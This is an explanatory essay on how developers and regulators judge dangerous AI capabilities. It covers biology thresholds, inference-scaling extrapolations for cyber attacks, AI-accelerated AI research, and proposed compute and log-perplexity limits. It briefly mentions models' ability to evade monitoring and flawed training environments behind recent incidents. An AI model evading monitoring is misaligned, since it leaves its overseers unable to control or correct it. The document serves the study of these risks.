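*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) keeps the unwanted text but trains the model to store what it learns from it in a separate set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. In models trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. A developer could also keep both versions and offer the complete one only to trusted users. *DETER* (2026) also uses the unwanted text, but trains the model so that teaching it the subject later takes more training.

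### How developers judged the risk in late 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Both thresholds largely concern knowledge that a model could supply in place of a person.

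In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold, and in November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Anthropic had judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help attackers with ample resources. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

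These judgements are precautionary, so they can differ from a trial's result without contradicting it. In May 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people who have basic scientific training. Some of the novices in the laboratory trial used that model, and their group did no better on the main outcome. But the trial could not rule out a doubling of success, and when the danger is this serious, a developer may reasonably act before anyone has shown that the model helps.

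OpenAI has started to test whether models can predict the results of unpublished experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test based on 21 such results from seven academics, in which the model reads a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment will support it. The model can't have memorised the results or find them by searching, so a good score would have to come from general knowledge and reasoning. However, 21 results are too few to measure the model's accuracy precisely. Another test measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own, but only in simulation, where manual skill doesn't matter.

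## Predicting dangerous capabilities from inference scaling alone

People sometimes predict that a model already in use will become dangerous once somebody spends enough on running it. In the strict form of this prediction, only the token budget changes, while the model and everything it can access stay the same. The evidence supports such predictions fairly well for some cyber attacks, but much less for biology. In AI research, the main danger would come from new models that the existing ones help to build.

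### What has to stay the same

Let $S(m,K,B)$ be the probability that a model $m$ completes some harmful task, given information and tools $K$ and a budget of $B$ tokens. Suppose the task becomes a serious concern at a success rate of $s^*$. The claim is that the model falls short of this rate at today's budget and reaches it at a larger one:

$$S(m,K,B)<s^*\le S(m,K,B')\quad\text{for some }B'>B$$

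To turn this into a forecast, one must also assume that somebody will pay for $B'$ tokens.

Suppose a released model fails to break into a test network in January and succeeds in June. If the only change was that it had ten times as many tokens in June, inference scaling explains the success. But if it also had a new scanning tool or a diagram of the network, $K$ changed, and that change might have been enough even with January's budget. If the developer updated the model in March, $m$ changed too. To separate the causes, researchers have to repeat the January test with the June budget. AISI's cyber tests include this kind of comparison.

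When token prices fall, the same money buys more inference, even though the model and the information it has stay the same. If prices fall tenfold, an attacker with $1,000 can run a model for ten times as long. A model can therefore become dangerous through inference scaling even if nobody spends more on running it.

### Extrapolating to a billion tokens

AISI estimated that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of leading models on cyber puzzles from about 2 hours to 14. Twenty times the tokens gave seven times the horizon, so the horizon grew as the budget raised to the power

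$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 20}\approx 0.65$$

If this trend continued, another twentyfold increase would multiply the horizon by seven again. The same calculation gives an exponent of about 0.60 for the one recent model whose horizon AISI reported.

| Token budget | Leading models | One recent model |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.5 million | 2 hours | 40 minutes |
| 50 million | 14 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | 98 hours | 24 hours |

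A sevenfold gain is 2.8 doublings. AISI estimated that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, so the same gain from better models would take about 13 months. But AISI measured that rate with the 2.5-million-token budget, and found that the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. If the doubling time shrinks in proportion, the gain would take about 8 months.

The run would be affordable for many attackers. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit always cost less than $60, so a billion-token run, 20 times as long, would cost up to about $1,200 at the same rate. One of the longest runs on MirrorCode, a benchmark that mostly allowed a billion tokens per attempt, cost $2,600. The price would be $50,000 if every token were new output at the $50 per million used earlier for GPT-6 Astra, but most of an agent's tokens come from rereading text, which is much cheaper.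 By comparison, 98 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $9,800.

Prices also depend on how an agent handles long texts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doubles the input price and charges 1.5 times the output price for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens, while Claude's per-token prices stay the same. An agent that regularly summarises its earlier work can avoid the surcharge, though it may lose details it needs later.

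#### What could break the trend

The 98-hour figure is extrapolated from two estimates. The second, 14 hours at 50 million tokens, is itself an extrapolation, because the longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours. If the true horizon at 50 million tokens were 10 hours, the same method would give 50 hours at a billion tokens.

AISI's other figures give very different estimates of how much expert work a billion tokens would cover. Its rough examples put a week's work at billions of tokens, so a billion would cover at most about 40 hours. The most efficient run on The Last Ones, its simulated company network, used about 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert work, so at that rate a billion would cover about 670 hours. The estimates differ partly because a single efficient success takes fewer tokens than succeeding 80% of the time.

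A longer run also gives the model more chances to lose track of what it has tried or to build on an early mistake. Older models levelled off on AISI's ranges well before their tokens ran out, and newer ones may do the same on tasks that take experts weeks. A very long run also gives a real target time to patch the flaw or detect the intruder. One MirrorCode run lasted 19 days.

The trend may not carry over to other subjects. With the cyber exponent, a 600-fold increase in tokens would multiply a time horizon by about 64. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, AISI raised the token budget slightly more than 600-fold, and scores rose by only 0.3 points on average. Scores and time horizons are different measures, but a forecast that applied the cyber trend to medicine would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

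### The case that tests understate danger

AISI argues that if a model's score is still rising when a test ends, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The longest tasks, which a fixed token budget cuts off first, may include the most dangerous ones. As tokens get cheaper, more people can afford larger budgets than the evaluators used. The argument holds even if some scores level off, and AISI says knowing where each one does is crucial.

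The argument is most useful to someone deciding whether a model is safe to release. A low score with little inference compute gives little reassurance if a determined user could use 100 times as much. But someone who treats every low score as a lower bound might expect danger from a model that lacks a skill or fact it would need no matter how much compute it used.

### Ord's argument about governance

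*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the effects of inference scaling depend on where developers use the extra compute. They can use it to serve customers, or during training to produce better data for the next model.

If most of the additional inference compute goes to serving customers, each task uses more compute, so a developer can run fewer copies of a new model at once. A company with enough chips for a million copies could run only 10,000 if each needed 100 times as much compute. Ord expects this to reduce the immediate impact of the first human-level systems, which might cost more than human workers for a while. Stealing a model's weights would also be less valuable to a thief who wanted to use the model widely, because they would still have to pay for inference.

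But a person who wants to do one harmful thing may need only one successful run of a model. Ord expects inference scaling to reduce some risks from widespread use but increase some risks of misuse, because more models become capable enough for someone willing to spend heavily on a few tasks.

His earlier essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute:

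$$\text{effective powers of ten}=\text{pretraining powers of ten}+0.7\times\text{inference powers of ten}$$

A model trained with $10^{24}$ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform like one trained with about $10^{26.8}$ operations, which Ord rounds to $10^{27}$. Ord's exponent of 0.7 converts inference compute into training compute, while the 0.65 in the cyber example relates tokens to the length of a task, so the similarity between the two numbers isn't evidence for either.

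The later report instead gives a range, in which a 10-fold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a 3-fold to 10-fold increase in pretraining. A 10,000-fold increase in inference compute would then be equivalent to anywhere from an 81-fold to a 10,000-fold increase in pretraining. Ord also warns that performance often levels off after inference compute has grown by a few powers of ten, and that getting past a plateau takes substantial research. That research usually produces new training or new methods, so inference compute is no longer the only thing that has changed.

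His scenario assumed that pretraining would stall or improve slowly, which is no longer true of the leading companies. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. His distinction between widespread use and a few expensive runs still holds, but inference scaling is no longer the main candidate explanation for progress.

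### Dangers that wait for knowledge or experiments

Some people expect missing information to delay certain dangers, however much anyone spends on tokens. The information bound supports this view when the missing fact is arbitrary and is in neither the model nor any source it can reach.

This view predicts a delay rather than permanent safety, and the length of the delay depends on what is missing. Someone can supply a published document in seconds. An experiment may take weeks, and learning to diagnose failures that no document describes may take years. A forecaster therefore has to identify what information a particular attacker lacks and estimate how long the attacker would need to get it.

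### Comparing the arguments on cyber and biology

The cyber evidence mostly favours AISI's view, because a model can use extra tokens to probe a network as well as to reason. Ord's point about running fewer copies is not very reassuring here, because an attacker with one target might need only a run costing a few thousand dollars. Missing knowledge matters more on a well-defended network, where every probe risks detection.

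The case for delay is stronger in biology. Heavier use of models did not clearly predict success in the novice trial, and the filtered models answered questions well once researchers supplied the relevant summaries. But nobody seems to have published an experiment on laboratory planning that raises only the token budget. HealthBench is a distant substitute, since it tests medical conversations.

Ord gives "acquiring information needed to access chemical or biological weapons" as an example of a task where inference scaling could increase misuse. The recall experiments cast doubt on this for a model without search. With a search tool, extra tokens could help much more, and the outcome would depend partly on what hazardous information is available online.

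Biology is not entirely knowledge-limited. In the novice trial's DNA task, about half of the final plans could not have worked, and better reasoning might have corrected many of them. Extra inference compute could therefore remove one obstacle to a biological project, but a lack of manual skill or an unavoidable experiment could still hold it back.

### AI research

AI research is unusually well suited to inference scaling because many experiments run on computers, and a model can often measure whether a change made training faster or improved a score. Experiments can still limit progress, since a large training run takes weeks and many chips, but more computation can partly relieve that bottleneck.

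*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that 50% time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

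Models did worse when success depended on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes an exercise in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although METR found that they were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

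These results fit AISI's suggestion that feedback determines where computation helps. A model can test 1,000 versions of a training program and keep the fastest. It could also write 1,000 evaluations, but if it can't recognise a useful one, someone has to read them all. More computation would help only if the model's own choices or its best ideas also improved.

METR's trend compares successive models, so it doesn't show how much an unchanged model would gain from a larger inference budget. To find out, METR could give one model the same research tasks at several budgets and have researchers judge only the result the model selects for submission.

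#### When running a model helps to build the next one

Running existing models can also create danger indirectly, by speeding up the development of their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined this effect at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work on AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration.

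Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, but said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Even if the conclusions are right, they don't confirm the strict claim about inference scaling. A company that runs its current model for longer may find a better training method, but the resulting danger comes from a new model with different parameters. This distinction may matter less for planning than in theory, since spending on inference would still have started the process.

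Ord describes how the process could become a loop. A developer improves a model's answers by giving it more inference compute, trains a new model to produce equally good answers without the extra compute, and repeats both steps. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. After 40 days, it had a rating of about 5,185 with search, far above the best human players. The final network's rating without search was 3,055, which is professional level.

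Go is ideal for this loop because the rules contain all the necessary information and every game has a clear winner. Ord noted in October 2025 that nobody had yet seen a company use the loop successfully on language models. The loop might work for mathematics and coding but fail in subjects where a developer can't tell which answers are better. If a fact is missing from both the model and its data, repeating the loop won't supply it.

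### Rules that count only training compute

Several laws use training computation to decide which models need extra oversight. The threshold is $10^{25}$ operations in the EU's AI Act and $10^{26}$ in California's SB 53, which also considers the developer's revenue. President Biden's executive order, since rescinded, also used $10^{26}$. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that such efforts largely assume that larger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced capabilities.

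Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a threshold based on it exempts most small developers. Models above the threshold can also benefit from inference scaling, so it will probably still cover the most capable systems. Ord therefore does not conclude that governments should abandon training thresholds.

But some strong models fall below these compute thresholds. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* reports that DeepSeek-R1 took about $3.5\times10^{24}$ operations to train, roughly a third of the EU threshold, yet matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. By the formula used earlier, pretraining the larger MiMo model took about $7.6\times10^{24}$ operations, not counting reinforcement learning. Neither case shows that extra inference alone can make a model below the threshold this strong, because both developers also trained their models to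 reason.

Adding inference compute to the total would not fix the problem, because a dangerous run could use too little computation to trigger a rule based on that total. Running a model the size of MiMo for a billion tokens takes about $8.4\times10^{19}$ operations, roughly one ninety-thousandth of its pretraining compute. Caparelli Piochi warns that an AI agent's inference compute can far exceed its training compute. That may be true across all customers' tasks, but it is very unlikely for a single attack.

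In an earlier essay, Ord identifies a deeper difficulty. Training thresholds regulate dangerous models, but the amount of inference depends on how people use them. A regulator can ask a company about a model before release, but can't know in advance how much inference compute each user will use. When anyone can download the weights, even the developer can't observe how much is used.

Regulators can partly get around this by testing what models can do. Ord notes that the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, whereas SB 53 does not allow this. The code of practice for the AI Act also requires developers to account for inference compute. Ord also suggests keeping the high threshold for ordinary models and setting a lower one, perhaps $10^{24}$, for models trained to use a lot of inference compute. He acknowledges that this would make the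 rules more complicated and the boundary less clear.

### Test budgets in safety frameworks

Companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that call for stronger protections. Anthropic's biology thresholds describe the help a model could give but don't specify how many tokens it may use in a test. Evaluators therefore have to choose a token budget, which can affect whether a model appears to reach a threshold.

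Anthropic's threshold for AI research avoids the problem by measuring what happens when staff use models with their real budgets. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a model meets the threshold when overall progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. The disadvantage is that the threshold applies only once the acceleration has started, or at least looks likely.

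A company still needs tests to identify dangers before they occur. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget available to users and run their tests at that level. This would prevent a company from testing a model at low effort and selling it at high effort. But a limit on each request doesn't limit the total reasoning, because a user can link thousands of requests together. People who download a model can also ignore the limit.

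A better starting point might be the money a plausible attacker would spend. If a developer thinks an attacker might spend $10,000 and expects token prices to fall by two-thirds before the next test, it should spend about $30,000 at today's prices. Given the cyber exponent, testing with a tenth of an attacker's tokens would understate the time horizon by a factor of about 4.5, and testing with a hundredth would understate it by about 20.

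Full-budget tests are expensive, so AISI is trying to predict their results from cheaper runs. It is also developing "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. This approach needs tasks of many lengths. If one group of tasks takes up to 10 million tokens and the next takes at least 200 million, the score will look flat at 50 million even though the model could solve the longer tasks with a larger budget. An evaluator might stop there and wrongly conclude that the model had reached its limit.

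In biology, the number of tokens may matter less than the other conditions of the test. A developer could learn more by giving the model relevant papers, laboratory software or an experienced user than by letting it think ten times as long without them. If the developer changes several of these conditions at once, it gets a more realistic estimate of the danger but learns less about which change mattered.

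### A limit based on predicting text

In late November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different way to limit AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is log-perplexity, another name for the loss used in pretraining:

$$\text{log-perplexity}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

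Here $n$ is the number of tokens in a test text and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position $i$. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and lower scores are better.

OpenAI's Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on this and other measures, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who also lead the company, made a broader case for limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for safeguards before each step up in capability (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter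 than people AI can get*).

OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 models on held-out code from its own software. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to these scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Crossing the whole range from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate but about seven weeks at the newer one, which leaves little time to develop safeguards between limits.

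Unlike a training-compute threshold, this measure detects more efficient training. If a company gets a better pretrained model from the same number of operations, its compute total stays the same but the model's log-perplexity falls.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who co-wrote the 2020 work on scaling laws, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning.

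*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), gives another of Kaplan's comparisons, in which GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

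Kaplan also argued that companies could easily evade the limit. A developer might change its training in a way that worsened the loss without making the finished model less capable. Companies might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of teaching models unwanted behavior. Anthropic trains models on thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

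The history of OpenAI's models supports Kaplan's main objection. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small.

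None of this isolates the effect of inference scaling. The reasoning models had new parameters as well as larger token budgets, so the difference between GPT-4o and o3 reflects both changes. Running either model for longer wouldn't change its pretraining loss. A limit on pretraining loss could therefore restrict which models people can run, but not how much computation they use to run them.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how fast progress would continue if companies couldn't improve pretraining. Among open reasoning models with the same pretraining perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a limit on pretraining would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, because companies facing such a limit would probably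 work harder on other methods.

Comparing models from different companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their log-perplexity per token. If two models each have a total loss of 350 on a page, but one divides it into 500 tokens and the other into 700, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would also need to test on the same text.

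The choice of test text also matters for measuring dangerous knowledge. A developer could remove hazardous biology documents from pretraining without making a model much worse at predicting OpenAI's code. Two models could therefore score the same on that code but differ greatly in how much they could help with a biological weapon. A single test on code might give some evidence of general ability, but very little evidence of which hazardous facts a model has stored.

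Kaplan suggests that companies also track finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first two depend on how many tokens a model may use during a test, so companies would have to agree on token limits to compare results. Outsiders would need information that companies usually keep private to track the third. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing some of it, including how a company divides its compute and how much of its research is done by AI.
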